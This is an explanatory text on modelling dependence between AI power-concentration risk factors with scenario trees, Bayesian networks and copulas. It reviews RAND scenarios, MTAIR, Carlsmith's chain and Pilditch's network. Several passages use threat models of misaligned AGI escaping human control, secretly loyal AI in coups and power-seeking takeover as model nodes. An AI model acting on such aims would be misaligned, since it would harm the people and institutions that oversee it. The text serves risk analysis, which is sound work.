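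The researchers discarded some combinations because of a belief about dependence. They considered an AI arms race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI had automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. In terms of probability, this would mean that an arms race has no chance of happening without automated research. But they also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A missing combination may therefore be unlikely or just less useful for planning.

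The researchers considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. That choice is reasonable for testing whether a policy would work in very different futures, but less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing one of them.

*How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, introduces eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. The scenarios focus on how centralised AGI development is and what happens to the balance of power between countries. Speed is not one of these two dimensions, so the set of scenarios doesn't show whether fast progress leads to centralisation. RAND also concentrated on the largest potential effects, which it described as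 "perhaps unlikely but significant". The share of the eight scenarios that involve centralised development is therefore a poor estimate of its probability.

### The number of probabilities a tree needs

A forecaster would need 511 probabilities to turn the centre's nine factors into a full scenario tree. The first factor needs one probability. The second needs two, because its probability may depend on whether the first happened. The third needs four, and the number doubles with each further factor. A tree with k yes-or-no factors therefore needs 2ᵏ − 1 probabilities, which is 7 for three factors and 1,023 for ten. If all ten factors were independent, ten probabilities would be enough.

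A forecaster who only wants the chance that all the factors happen can ignore most of the tree. In the example, the 7.2% depends on three of the seven inputs (20%, 60% and 60%). For ten factors, ten probabilities would be enough, but the last would be the chance of one event in a world where the nine others had already happened, which is hard to imagine in detail. Without the other branches, the forecaster also couldn't check the marginals.

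Another way to save effort is to assume that some branches have the same probability. The example gives F a 35% chance if either X or L alone has happened, so it needs only six different numbers. If the chance of each factor depended only on how many earlier factors had happened, ten factors would need 55 numbers. That assumption is often wrong. Exclusive access and loyal AI probably weaken courts and rival firms in different ways, and some factors may have no direct effect on others. When some direct effects are absent, a Bayesian network can represent the same probabilities as the tree with fewer numbers.

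## How does a Bayesian network represent common causes?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows that form no cycles. Each variable has a probability conditional on the variables that point to it. The network can represent a common cause, such as rapid AI progress, as a variable with an arrow to each risk factor it affects.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable is a node. An arrow from exclusive access (X) to loyal AI (L) makes X a parent of L, which means that the probability of L may depend directly on X. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. A node without parents needs only a marginal probability.

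To find the probability of a complete set of outcomes, we take the matching entry from each table and multiply:

P(x₁, …, xₖ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₖ | parents of xₖ)

This factorisation comes from the product rule. Because the arrows contain no cycles, we can list the variables so that parents always come before their children. The product rule then conditions each variable on all the variables before it in the list. We can condition on only the parents and get the same joint distribution if each variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parents.

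The example tree becomes a network with arrows from X to L, from X to F (the failure of outside checks) and from L to F. The tables for X, L and F hold one, two and four probabilities, the same seven as in the tree, so the probability of all three events is again 7.2%. Because the network has every possible arrow, it includes no independence assumptions that would reduce the number of probabilities to estimate.

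### What a missing arrow means

Suppose a forecaster believes that exclusive access weakens outside checks only by helping a group obtain loyal AI. The forecaster then removes the arrow from X to F, and the table for F needs only two numbers, which can be calculated from the tree's invented figures. L happens in 20% of cases, and L and F happen together in 10%, so P(F|L) is 50%. F happens without L in another 10% of cases, and L is absent in 80%, so P(F|not L) is 12.5%. The probability of all three events is now 20% × 60% × 50% = 6.0%, although each event still has a marginal probability of 20%.

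X and F remain dependent in this smaller network. After X, the chance of F is 60% × 50% + 40% × 12.5% = 35%, well above 20%. Leaving out the arrow from X to F assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether L has happened, also knowing whether X has happened doesn't change the chance of F. That was false in the original tree, where the chance of F with loyal AI was 60% if the group also had exclusive access and 35% if it didn't.

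The arrow probably belongs in the diagram, because exclusive access could leave rival firms and the press without AI good enough to detect or resist a plot, whatever systems the army uses. Reviewers should look for missing arrows like this one, since each omission is an assumption that the diagram doesn't show.

### Rapid progress as a common cause

Now suppose that X, L and F don't affect one another, but rapid AI progress (T) makes all of them more likely. The network's only arrows run from T to each of the three. The inputs below are again invented.

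| | Rapid progress | No rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of X, and likewise of L and of F | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of all three | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Contribution to the total | 3.125% | 0.075% |

Each risk factor has a marginal probability of 25% × 50% + 75% × 10% = 20%, as before. The probability that all three occur is 3.2%, four times the 0.8% it would be if they were independent. Almost 98% of that 3.2% comes from futures with rapid progress.

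In this network, each pair of risk factors has a 7% probability of occurring together. That alone would allow the probability of all three occurring together to be anywhere from 0% to 7%. The network gives a single value of 3.2% because it assumes that the risk factors are independent once we know whether progress is rapid.

That assumption can fail in several ways. "Rapid" covers many speeds, and the fastest would presumably raise all three risks further. Another common cause, such as weak political institutions, could be missing, or one risk factor could help cause another. An arrow from X to L easily adds this last kind of dependence. Suppose that if progress is rapid, L has a 70% chance with exclusive access and a 30% chance without it, and that if progress isn't rapid, those chances are 55% and 5%. The marginals stay at 20%, but the probability of all three rises to 4.8%.

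With three risk factors, the common-cause network needs seven numbers, the same as a full tree. With ten factors, it needs 21, while the tree needs 1,023.

### Updating on one risk factor

When a forecaster learns that one event has happened, a Bayesian network gives new probabilities for all the others. Suppose a group gains exclusive access. This happens in 20% of cases, and it happens together with rapid progress in 12.5% of all cases, so the probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 12.5% / 20% = 62.5%. The probability that outside checks fail then rises from 20% to 62.5% × 50% + 37.5% × 10% = 35%.

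If loyal AI appears as well, the probability of rapid progress rises to about 89% and the chance of F to about 46%. X and L are evidence about how fast AI is advancing, which affects the checks, but neither has itself weakened them. If the forecaster already knew that progress was rapid, the chance of F would be 50% regardless of X and L.

Arrows that meet at the same node have the opposite property, because independent causes become dependent when somebody observes their common effect. Suppose that loyal AI appears if either of two independent causes occurs, a plot or an arms race, each with an invented probability of 20%. Once we see loyal AI, the probability of a plot rises from 20% to about 56%. If we then learn that there was an arms race, it falls back to 20%, because the arms race already explains the loyal AI.

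### Observing is different from preventing

Learning that no group gains exclusive access somewhat lowers the probabilities of the other risks in the common-cause network. The probability of rapid progress falls from 25% to about 16%, and the probability of outside checks failing falls from 20% to 16.25%.

If a government prevents exclusive access, those figures don't change. AI progress is as fast as it would have been, so F keeps its 20% chance. To represent a policy like this, an analyst deletes the arrows into X, sets X to "no", and leaves every other table unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory, writes do(X = no) for this operation to distinguish it from observing that X is absent.

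The difference matters if two risk factors are enough for AI power concentration. Before any policy, at least two happen in 14.6% of cases. With X prevented, L and F still coincide 7% of the time. A forecaster who conditioned on the absence of X would get 4.75% and overestimate the policy's effect. Preventing rapid progress would do much more in this example, reducing the probability of each risk factor to 10% and the probability of all three from 3.2% to 0.1%.

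These calculations require the arrows to point from causes to effects, and the probabilities alone can't establish that they do. If we reversed the arrow between T and X and adjusted the two tables, the network would still give every event the same probability. But the new diagram would wrongly imply that preventing exclusive access slows AI progress.

### Nodes with many parents

A node's table doubles in length with each yes-or-no parent, so ten parents require 1,024 numbers. A common shortcut is the noisy-OR table, which treats each parent as a separate possible cause. If parent i has happened, it brings about the effect with probability qᵢ, independently of the other parents. The effect may also happen with some small probability when no parent has, which modellers call the leak. It fails to happen only if the leak and all the active causes fail to produce it:

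P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The product includes only those parents that have happened. Ten parents need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

In the tree, the invented probabilities of F were 10% with neither X nor L, 35% with one and 60% with both. A leak of 10% and a q of about 28% for each parent reproduce the first two figures. With both parents, however, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 53%, which would lower the probability of all three events from 7.2% to 6.4%. Using 60% therefore means assuming that exclusive access and loyal AI reinforce each other more than two separate causes would.

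Noisy-OR also can't represent two causes that are less dangerous together than either is alone, for example because the combination provokes more resistance. Modeling that case requires the full conditional probability table.

### Feedback needs copies of the variables

According to the coup paper, exclusive access (X) and secret loyalty (L) can each lead to the other. Arrows in both directions would create a cycle, and the factorisation would no longer work. In the tree, P(L|X) and P(X|L) are both 60%, so their product is 36%, but X and L occur together in only 12% of cases.

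A dynamic Bayesian network avoids cycles by giving each variable a separate copy for each period. Exclusive access this year can then point to loyal AI next year, and loyal AI this year can point to exclusive access next year. These arrows create no cycle because none of them points backwards in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X and L each have a 10% chance of happening in the first period, independently of each other, and are permanent once they happen. In the second period, each has a 10% chance if it hasn't happened yet, or 40% if the other one has. By the end, the probability is 21.7% that each has happened and 9.0% that both have. Multiplying the marginals would give 4.7% for both. The modeler has to estimate how each variable affects the others in every period, or assume that these effects stay constant.

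### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors have duplicate pumps and emergency generators so that one can take over if another fails, but a flood, a design flaw or the same maintenance mistake can disable all of them. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have represented these common causes with a simple model called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from shared causes that disable every copy, while the rest are independent.

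Suppose two pumps each fail to start 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. If β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%, then a shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time, and each has a further 0.9% chance of failing by itself. Both then fail about 0.108% of the time, nearly 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. With a third pump, all three would still fail about 0.1% of the time, because the shared cause would disable the third pump too.

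This is a Bayesian network in which one parent, the shared cause, has an arrow to each pump. It is cruder than the network for rapid progress, because the shared cause always disables every pump. A β of only about 13% would give the same 3.2% if the model were applied to X, L and F.

Engineers can estimate β from failure records. Operators regularly test standby pumps and generators and record the failures, and the industry can pool these records from many similar plants over many years so that analysts can count how often several components failed together. Nobody has comparable records for AI power concentration, so the 13% could only be a judgement.

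### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project set out to map the arguments about catastrophic risks from AI. It began publishing in 2021 with a sequence of eight posts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presented them as a preliminary version for experts to criticise. The map extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the map covers analogies and general expectations about AI, paths to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of later progress, systems that learn goals of their own, the effect of safety research, and ways in which humans could lose control.

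The inputs were a literature review and conversations with experts. The 2022 report describes software that can incorporate probability estimates, so it mainly provides a structure for making estimates.

The project also did not build a strict Bayesian network. A member of the team gave several reasons in the forum thread *who is working on structured crowd forecasting*. A node needs a value for every combination of its own levels and its parents' levels, so a three-level node with four three-level parents needs 243 values (or 162, since each row has to add up to 100%). The modeller also has to firmly assert conditional independence, and redo large parts of the network if the assertion is wrong.

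The team used Analytica, a commercial modelling program that allows continuous variables and arbitrary formulas. The team member conceded that, unlike a Bayesian network, it cannot generally pass evidence backwards from an observed effect to its causes. The team member also claimed that nodes in Analytica don't need to be conditionally independent. Modellers can indeed write formulas without that assumption, but a simulation that draws two quantities separately still treats them as independent.

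The team's later Analytica model has this problem. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six propositions, from dangerous systems becoming feasible to their takeover being an existential catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the earlier propositions, so the multiplication is valid. Carlsmith's inputs give about 5%, and the median among the report's reviewers is about 9%. Users can enter their own figures and give some weight to more general arguments, such as the poor record of long-range forecasts.

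The model represents uncertainty about each of its six inputs with a probability distribution and draws from these distributions independently, though the team acknowledged that the inputs are probably correlated. The structure was checked informally at a workshop, where participants struggled with a step that combined futures where well-behaved AI already defends society with futures where no such AI exists. A common cause would be useful at that step, because the answer differs so much between the two kinds of future.

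### Pilditch's network

Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* uses a Bayesian network in the strict sense, with 11 yes-or-no nodes, to estimate the chance that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Pilditch, who specialises in reasoning under uncertainty and not in AI, entered the paper for a prize from the philanthropic Future Fund.

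Four conditions are all necessary for the catastrophe: the AGI exists, has misaligned goals, can escape human control, and has enough power over the systems around it. A fifth node represents whether people want to build and deploy the AGI. Five nodes have no parents. For 2070, Pilditch gave these probabilities:

- 65% that enough affordable computing power exists
- 65% that a viable AGI design exists
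- 50% that its users can't recognise its dangerous features
- 40% that they don't understand the system they put it into
- 20% that this system is vulnerable

The result is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. If AGI exists by those dates, the figures rise to 5.32% and 11.22%. Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times for each year with varying inputs, and the standard deviation for the 1.68% result is 1.25 percentage points.

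A viable design is a common cause of all four necessary conditions, which makes them much more likely to occur together. With the central inputs for 2070, the marginal probabilities are about 44% each for misaligned goals and for escape from control, 13% for sufficient power, and 32% for a finished AGI. If the conditions were independent, all four would hold in 0.8% of cases, but in the network all four hold in 2.7%.

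The node for human incentives, by contrast, lowers the probability of catastrophe. If an AGI has misaligned goals and can escape control, there is only a 1% chance that people who recognise this will want it. The chance that people want an AGI with all the dangerous features is therefore about 40%, compared with 66% for AGI overall. If that chance stayed at 66%, the central inputs would give a catastrophe probability of 2.4% instead of 1.6%. A similar node would be useful in a model of power grabs, where rival firms and politicians might react to visible warning signs.

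The network still leaves out some likely dependence. It has no arrow between computing power and a viable design, and no common cause for them, so both are available in 65% × 65% = 42% of cases. Rapid AI progress would presumably make both more likely. If the two were always available together, the central result would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%.

Pilditch argues that ignoring structure leads to large errors, but one of the introductory examples doesn't show this. If AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible, and somebody builds it 80% of the time when it is feasible, the probability that somebody builds it is 24%. Pilditch then adds human incentives as a second parent and gets about 17%, attributing the difference to the missing node. But the new inputs imply that somebody builds a feasible AGI only 56% of the time instead of 80%, and this drop explains the lower result without a diagram.

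Pilditch colours each table entry by how well supported it is, describes many entries as plausible placeholders, and leaves a systematic sensitivity analysis and a dynamic version for later work. Pilditch also notes that another analysis reached a very similar estimate. That analysis studied uncertainty in Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, and Pilditch took inputs from Carlsmith too, so the two estimates have a common cause and their agreement is weak confirmation.

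### Extracting networks with language models

Building such models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) estimates that each MTAIR formalisation took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. The master's thesis presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network.

AMTAIR first uses a language model to list the claims in a text and which claims influence which others. The program then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the model answers by copying a figure stated in the text or interpreting a word such as "likely". Meyer separated these two stages after early attempts produced wrong nodes, reversed arrows and a different structure on each run.

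The main demonstration uses Carlsmith's report. Meyer models a policy by assuming that mandatory safety certification cuts the chance that a misaligned system is deployed from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The existential risk then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. When probabilities are multiplied in a chain, reducing one by three quarters always reduces the result by three quarters, so the assumed effect of certification accounts for nearly all of this drop.

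For comparison, two people independently extracted a network by hand from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost entirely on the main structure, but some of their conditional probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. In the common-cause example, if one reader gave F a 35% chance under rapid progress and another gave it 65%, they would get probabilities of 2.3% and 4.1% that all three risk factors occur. Two readers and one paper are too few to show how well people agree in general. Meyer leaves a full validation of AMTAIR to future work, and the thesis's *Discussion* chapter describes adversarial tests that still need to be run.

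Meyer handles correlated inputs by first assuming independence, then finding where that assumption affects the answer and adding detail there. The *Discussion* chapter suggests adding hidden common causes, calculating bounds, or using copulas in response to the objection that Bayesian networks assume conditional independence. That objection applies only to arrows a modeller has left out, but a program that extracts arrows from a text will leave out any link the text doesn't mention.

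MTAIR and Pilditch mainly model misaligned AI, as does AMTAIR's main demonstration. The network in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper comes closest to modeling a human power grab. It includes corporate power concentration and stable repressive regimes, but as steps towards an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't model how a small group would gain that power. No published Bayesian network with estimated probabilities appears to have AI power concentration as its outcome.

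## How does a copula join separate forecasts, and why does its shape matter?

A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. It suits a forecaster who has a probability for each risk factor and some idea of how strongly the factors are linked, but can't fill in all the conditional probabilities that a tree or a Bayesian network needs. The marginals could come from different people, such as an industry analyst for exclusive access (X), a military analyst for loyal AI (L) and a constitutional lawyer for the failure of outside checks (F). The forecaster chooses a copula to supply the dependence, and that choice can matter as much as the marginals.

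### Sklar's theorem

Copulas work with percentiles instead of the original units. If there is a 90% chance that the leading AI project's lead over its nearest rival will be 12 months or less, a lead of 12 months is at the 90th percentile. The marginal distribution function, written F₁(x₁), converts the lead in months to its percentile. A copula C takes one percentile for each quantity and gives the probability that every quantity is at or below its percentile.

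Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, states that we can write any joint distribution in this form:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The left side is the probability that all n quantities are at or below the values x₁ to xₙ. On the right, F₁ to Fₙ fully describe the individual quantities, and C fully describes their dependence. Conversely, any set of marginals combined with any copula gives a coherent joint distribution, so a forecaster can revise one marginal without changing the rest of the model.

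A yes-or-no event enters the model through a threshold. For example, X might happen if the lead is in the top 20% of its distribution. If two events each have marginal probability p, the chance that neither happens is C(1 − p, 1 − p), and so:

P(both) = 2p − 1 + C(1 − p, 1 − p)

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula gives each risk factor a hidden score from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The risk factor occurs if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.84 for a probability of 20%. The scores are correlated, so high ones tend to occur together. Banks use the same idea for loans. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a borrower defaults when a score for its net liabilities crosses a threshold.

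In the simplest version, called the one-factor model, every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ:

Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Here Zᵢ is the hidden score of factor i, M is a normal score that all the factors share, and εᵢ is a separate normal score for each factor. Once we know that M has the value m, the events are independent, and each has the probability

p(m) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ))

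where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. M resembles rapid progress in the common-cause network, except that it can take any value instead of only "yes" or "no".

With the invented marginals of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, each risk factor has a 12% chance of happening if M is at its average, 42% if M is one standard deviation above it, and 79% if M is two above. The probability that X, L and F all happen is the average of p(m)³ over all values of M, which is 5.0%. With a correlation of 0.34, all three happen 3.2% of the time and each pair coincides 7.0% of the time, and both figures match the common-cause network.

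The correlation ρ applies to the hidden scores and is higher than the correlation between the events themselves. Two 20% events that coincide 7% of the time have a correlation of about 0.19. If a forecaster entered 0.19 as ρ, the events would coincide only 5.6% of the time in the model.

### The same rank correlation with different tails

Other copulas can have the same overall correlation and give very different probabilities for rare events. To compare them fairly, we need a measure that doesn't depend on the marginals, such as Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. If we draw two possible futures at random, τ is the probability that the one with the higher score for X also has the higher score for L, minus the probability that it has the lower score for L. If τ is 1/3, the two scores rank the futures in the same order two-thirds of the time.

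The table gives the formulas for independence and three common copulas. The last column gives upper tail dependence, which the next subsection explains. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025) uses the same formulas for τ and tail dependence, and *Measuring Extreme Tail Association* (2026) gives the Gumbel copula in this form.

| Copula | C(u, v) | Kendall's τ | Upper tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
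| Independence | u × v | 0 | 0 |
| Clayton, θ > 0 | (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ / (θ + 2) | 0 |
| Gaussian, −1 < ρ < 1 | Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)) | (2/π) × arcsin ρ | 0 |
| Gumbel, δ ≥ 1 | exp(−[(−ln u)^δ + (−ln v)^δ]^(1/δ)) | 1 − 1/δ | 2 − 2^(1/δ) |

Φ_ρ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal scores with correlation ρ. A Clayton copula with θ = 1, a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with δ = 1.5 all have a Kendall's τ of 1/3. The next table shows the chance that two risk factors both happen under each copula.

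| Marginal probability of each factor (invented) | Independence | Clayton | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.42% |

The Gumbel result is about 1.5 times the Clayton result when each factor has a probability of 20%, and about 21 times when each has a probability of 1%. The rarer the risk factors, the more the result depends on the copula's shape. A forecaster who thinks exclusive access and loyal AI are both fairly likely can focus on estimating the strength of the link, but one who gives each a probability of 1% also has to consider the shape.

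The Clayton results are low because this copula concentrates dependence among low scores. If X is very far from happening, L probably is too, but a high score for X is only weak evidence about L. With θ = 1, the chance that both happen is 2p² / (1 + p), which is never more than twice the chance under independence.

Mirroring the Clayton copula moves the dependence to the high scores. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market--Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026) uses the mirrored version for financial losses that tend to be large together. The mirrored copula's τ is still 1/3, but the chance that both events happen becomes p / (2 − p), or 11.1%, 2.6% and 0.50% for the three marginals in the table. When each event has a 1% chance, choosing the wrong orientation changes the joint probability by a factor of 25.

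The copula's shape also matters in the full example, where all three factors must occur. If every pair has a τ of 1/3 and each factor has its invented probability of 20%, the chance that X, L and F all occur is about 2.9% with a Clayton copula, 5.0% with a Gaussian and 7.7% with a Gumbel, compared with 0.8% under independence.

### Tail dependence

Upper tail dependence is the limiting chance that one quantity is extremely high given that another is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises:

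λ = limit of (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u) as u approaches 1

The numerator is the probability that both quantities are above their percentile u, and the denominator is the probability that the first one is. The ratio is therefore the conditional probability that the second quantity is above its percentile u given that the first is, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. Lower tail dependence is the same measure for extremely low values.

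For the Gumbel copula, C(u, u) equals u raised to the power 2^(1/δ). When u is close to 1, this is approximately 1 − 2^(1/δ) × (1 − u), so the ratio approaches 2 − 2^(1/δ). With δ = 1.5, the limit is about 0.41, so if one event happens, the other has at least a 41% chance of happening, however rare both are.

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. If one hidden score equals some high value t, the other score has an average of ρt and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). As t rises, the gap between t and ρt grows but the standard deviation stays the same, so the other score becomes less and less likely to reach t. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of the second event given the first is 24% if each event has a probability of 5%, 13% if each has a probability of 1%, and 5% if each has a probability of 0.1%.

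This decline is still much slower than under independence. Siburg (2026), in *Comparing and measuring intermediate tail dependence*, studies differences between copulas that all have zero tail dependence. As two events, each with probability p, become rarer, the chance that both happen shrinks roughly in proportion to p^κ, where κ is the tail order. The tail order is 2 under independence and 2 / (1 + ρ) for a Gaussian copula with positive correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 4/3. At that correlation, making each event ten times rarer makes both happening together somewhat more than 20 times rarer, compared with 100 times under independence and about 10 times with the Gumbel copula.

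Siburg proves that no single number describing the tail, which a forecaster might use in place of τ, can fully rank these copulas by how likely joint extremes are. Any measure consistent with his ranking must give the same value to all copulas with the same tail order, except at a countable set of tail orders.

Small changes to a copula can also eliminate tail dependence. The standard copulas treat the two quantities symmetrically, and a common way to make a copula asymmetric is to combine it with the independence copula in unequal amounts. *Bayesian nonparametric mixtures of asymmetric Archimedean copulas* (2026) shows that any such mixing removes the Clayton copula's lower tail dependence, while the Gumbel copula keeps some of its upper tail dependence as long as both quantities stay partly linked.

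Tail dependence can reverse who bears a risk. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, simulates frost insurance for three regions. The contracts pay a limited amount when a weather index reaches a trigger, and average payouts equal average losses. Because the payouts are capped and the losses aren't, the insurer avoids much of the cost of disasters expected less than once in several decades. But if the regions tend to have their worst frosts together, the capped payouts accumulate and the insurer bears that extreme risk again. A model based only on correlation misses this reversal.

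### Yes-or-no events fit many copulas

If the quantities are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. Yes-or-no events don't determine the copula, because they fix its value at only a few points. For two events that each have a 20% probability, the only value that matters is C(0.8, 0.8), the probability that neither happens. All copulas with the same value at that point give the same joint distribution.

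Suppose forecasters agree that two events each have a 20% chance of happening and that there is a 7% chance of both happening (again, invented figures). A Clayton copula with θ of about 1.15, a Gaussian copula with ρ of about 0.34 and a Gumbel copula with δ of about 1.19 all fit this forecast, so it gives no reason to choose one over the others. Suppose new evidence then lowers the probability of each event to 1%, and the forecasters keep the same copula. The chance of both is then 0.02% with the Clayton copula, 0.07% with the Gaussian and 0.21% with the Gumbel.

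For three events, the value of C(0.8, 0.8, 0.8) also matters. If each pair of X, L and F coincides 7% of the time, the chance of all three is about 3.2% with the Clayton and Gaussian copulas and 4.1% with the Gumbel, although the pairwise figures are consistent with anything from 0% to 7%. The three results are close only because each copula imposes the same kind of symmetrical pattern on the events, so their agreement is not evidence that the pattern is correct. None of these copulas can represent a case where outside checks become stronger once a group has both exclusive access and loyal AI.

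### The Gaussian copula and the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, banks pooled loans and bonds into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which came to include securities backed by mortgages. Investors bought layers of a pool, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, while the highest lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted. The value of the highest tranche therefore depended on how likely many defaults were to happen together, which analysts commonly estimated with a Gaussian copula.

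According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), Oldrich Vasicek developed the first such model in finance. David X. Li later introduced copula functions explicitly, borrowing the idea from actuarial science. Credit rating agencies and investment banks used such models.

The journalist Felix Salmon (2009) argued in *Recipe for Disaster*, a cover story for Wired, that the formula played a major part in causing the losses, and that people ignored warnings about its limitations because it was making them so much money. The Columbia Journalism Review praised the story for explaining how Li's paper had allowed the market for mortgage securities to grow so quickly.

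MacKenzie and Spears agree that the Gaussian copula was implicated in the crisis, but they think Salmon's argument needs qualifying. They draw on 114 interviews with people in the industry, including 29 with quants, the specialists who build financial models. Eight of the quant interviews took place before the crisis, so hindsight can't have influenced them. In their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), they report that five of the eight discussed whether the model was adequate. Four were critical, including people who had helped to develop it. The fifth came closest to defending it, but was trying out another copula and admitted that the model underestimated extreme events.

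The quants' main complaint was that one correlation couldn't reproduce market prices. In the model, the correlation belonged to the whole pool, so it should have been the same for every tranche. In practice, the quants always had to use a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for those in the middle. This pattern would appear if the market expected defaults to be strongly dependent in the tail, but it isn't conclusive evidence that the market did. One interviewee said buyers wouldn't bother with a very safe tranche unless it paid some minimum return, whatever the model implied.

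Almost every bank kept the Gaussian copula even after more attractive alternatives appeared in the later 2000s. MacKenzie and Spears attribute this to how banks were organised. Traders could be credited with a deal's expected profit on its first day, which affected their bonuses, but this was difficult if their model differed much from the one the bank's accountants used. Risk controllers could also block a trade that looked unsafe in their own model. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, O'Neil (2012) welcomed this research's attention to the pressures on quants inside investment banks.

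Five interviews are a small sample, and some of the interviewees may have learned from 2005, when CDO traders had trouble with the same models. Still, their criticisms make it hard to believe that a formula fooled the people who understood it best, and are consistent with Salmon's claim that users ignored the warnings because the business was profitable. The two accounts differ mainly on whether to blame the mathematics or the institutions that kept relying on it.

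### Estimating a tail without data

Banks have far more data on defaults than anyone has on AI power grabs, yet De Vecchi and colleagues argue that even banks usually can't estimate joint default probabilities accurately. In their example of 500 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default in a year, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1 gives only about a 0.1% chance that more than 41 default.

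They then ask how much larger that figure could be in a slightly different model. They set the allowed difference using a t copula, which divides all the hidden scores by the same random quantity, so that occasionally many of them become extreme together. Its degrees of freedom control how often this happens, and with 20 degrees of freedom it can be hard to tell apart from a Gaussian copula in real data. Among all models at least as close to the Gaussian one as this t copula, the worst case at the 0.1% level is that all 500 loans default. One such model follows the Gaussian copula except in the worst 0.15% of years, when every loan defaults.

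Whether this change is small depends on how one measures the distance between the two models. If one loan defaults, another particular loan has about a 2% chance of defaulting in the Gaussian model and about a 16% chance in the model with the rare disaster. A bank with long, detailed records might notice the difference, so the result is less alarming for such a bank than it first appears. Forecasters of AI power concentration have no such records, and they can't rule out a rare state in which all the risk factors occur together.

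A copula can fit well overall and still be wrong about the extremes that matter, so more data wouldn't necessarily identify the right tail behaviour. *Archimedean Copula Inference via Taylor-Mode AD* (2026) fits several copulas to the returns of 98 stocks in the S&P 500. A Gumbel model fits best, even though it has no lower tail dependence and the stocks are slightly more likely to fall sharply together than rise sharply together. An investor worried about a crash would need a different copula.

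There is no record of AI power grabs to guide the choice of copula, so a forecaster could calculate the result with several and report the range. In the example, with a τ of 1/3, the probability of all three risk factors occurring together ranges from 2.9% to 7.7%, depending on the copula. A forecaster who wants a narrower range needs a reason to believe that dependence is stronger or weaker in extreme cases. One possible reason is that an extremely large lead in AI would help a group with almost everything else, including obtaining loyal systems and defeating outside checks, while a modest lead might not help much. This argument, which is not based on measurement, would favour a shape like the Gumbel copula's.

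### Association and intervention

A copula describes which events tend to occur together, but not why. Like a scenario tree, it therefore can't show whether preventing exclusive access would make loyal AI less likely.

Because a copula lets an analyst change one marginal separately, it can be easy to overlook what that change assumes. For example, an analyst might represent a policy by lowering the probability of X from 20% to 5% and leaving the other marginals and the copula alone. This assumes that the policy leaves the probabilities of L and F and the link between the hidden scores unchanged.

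The one-factor model makes the second assumption easier to question. Suppose M is the speed of AI progress, the correlation is 0.5, and a policy keeps M at its average. Each risk factor then has a 12% chance of occurring, and the chance of all three falls from 5.0% to 0.16%. The policy has removed the dependence as well as lowering the marginals. But the analyst has to assume that M is the speed of progress, because the copula would be the same if M were the weakness of political institutions.

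### Perrier's framework for AI risk

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes using these methods to model accidents and losses in organisations that adopt AI. An analyst divides a process into stages, gives each stage a distribution of losses or delays, and links the stages. Perrier recommends a copula for continuous outcomes such as costs, and a Markov chain for stages that move between states such as "working" and "failed". In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The analyst then simulates the process many times, with and without AI.

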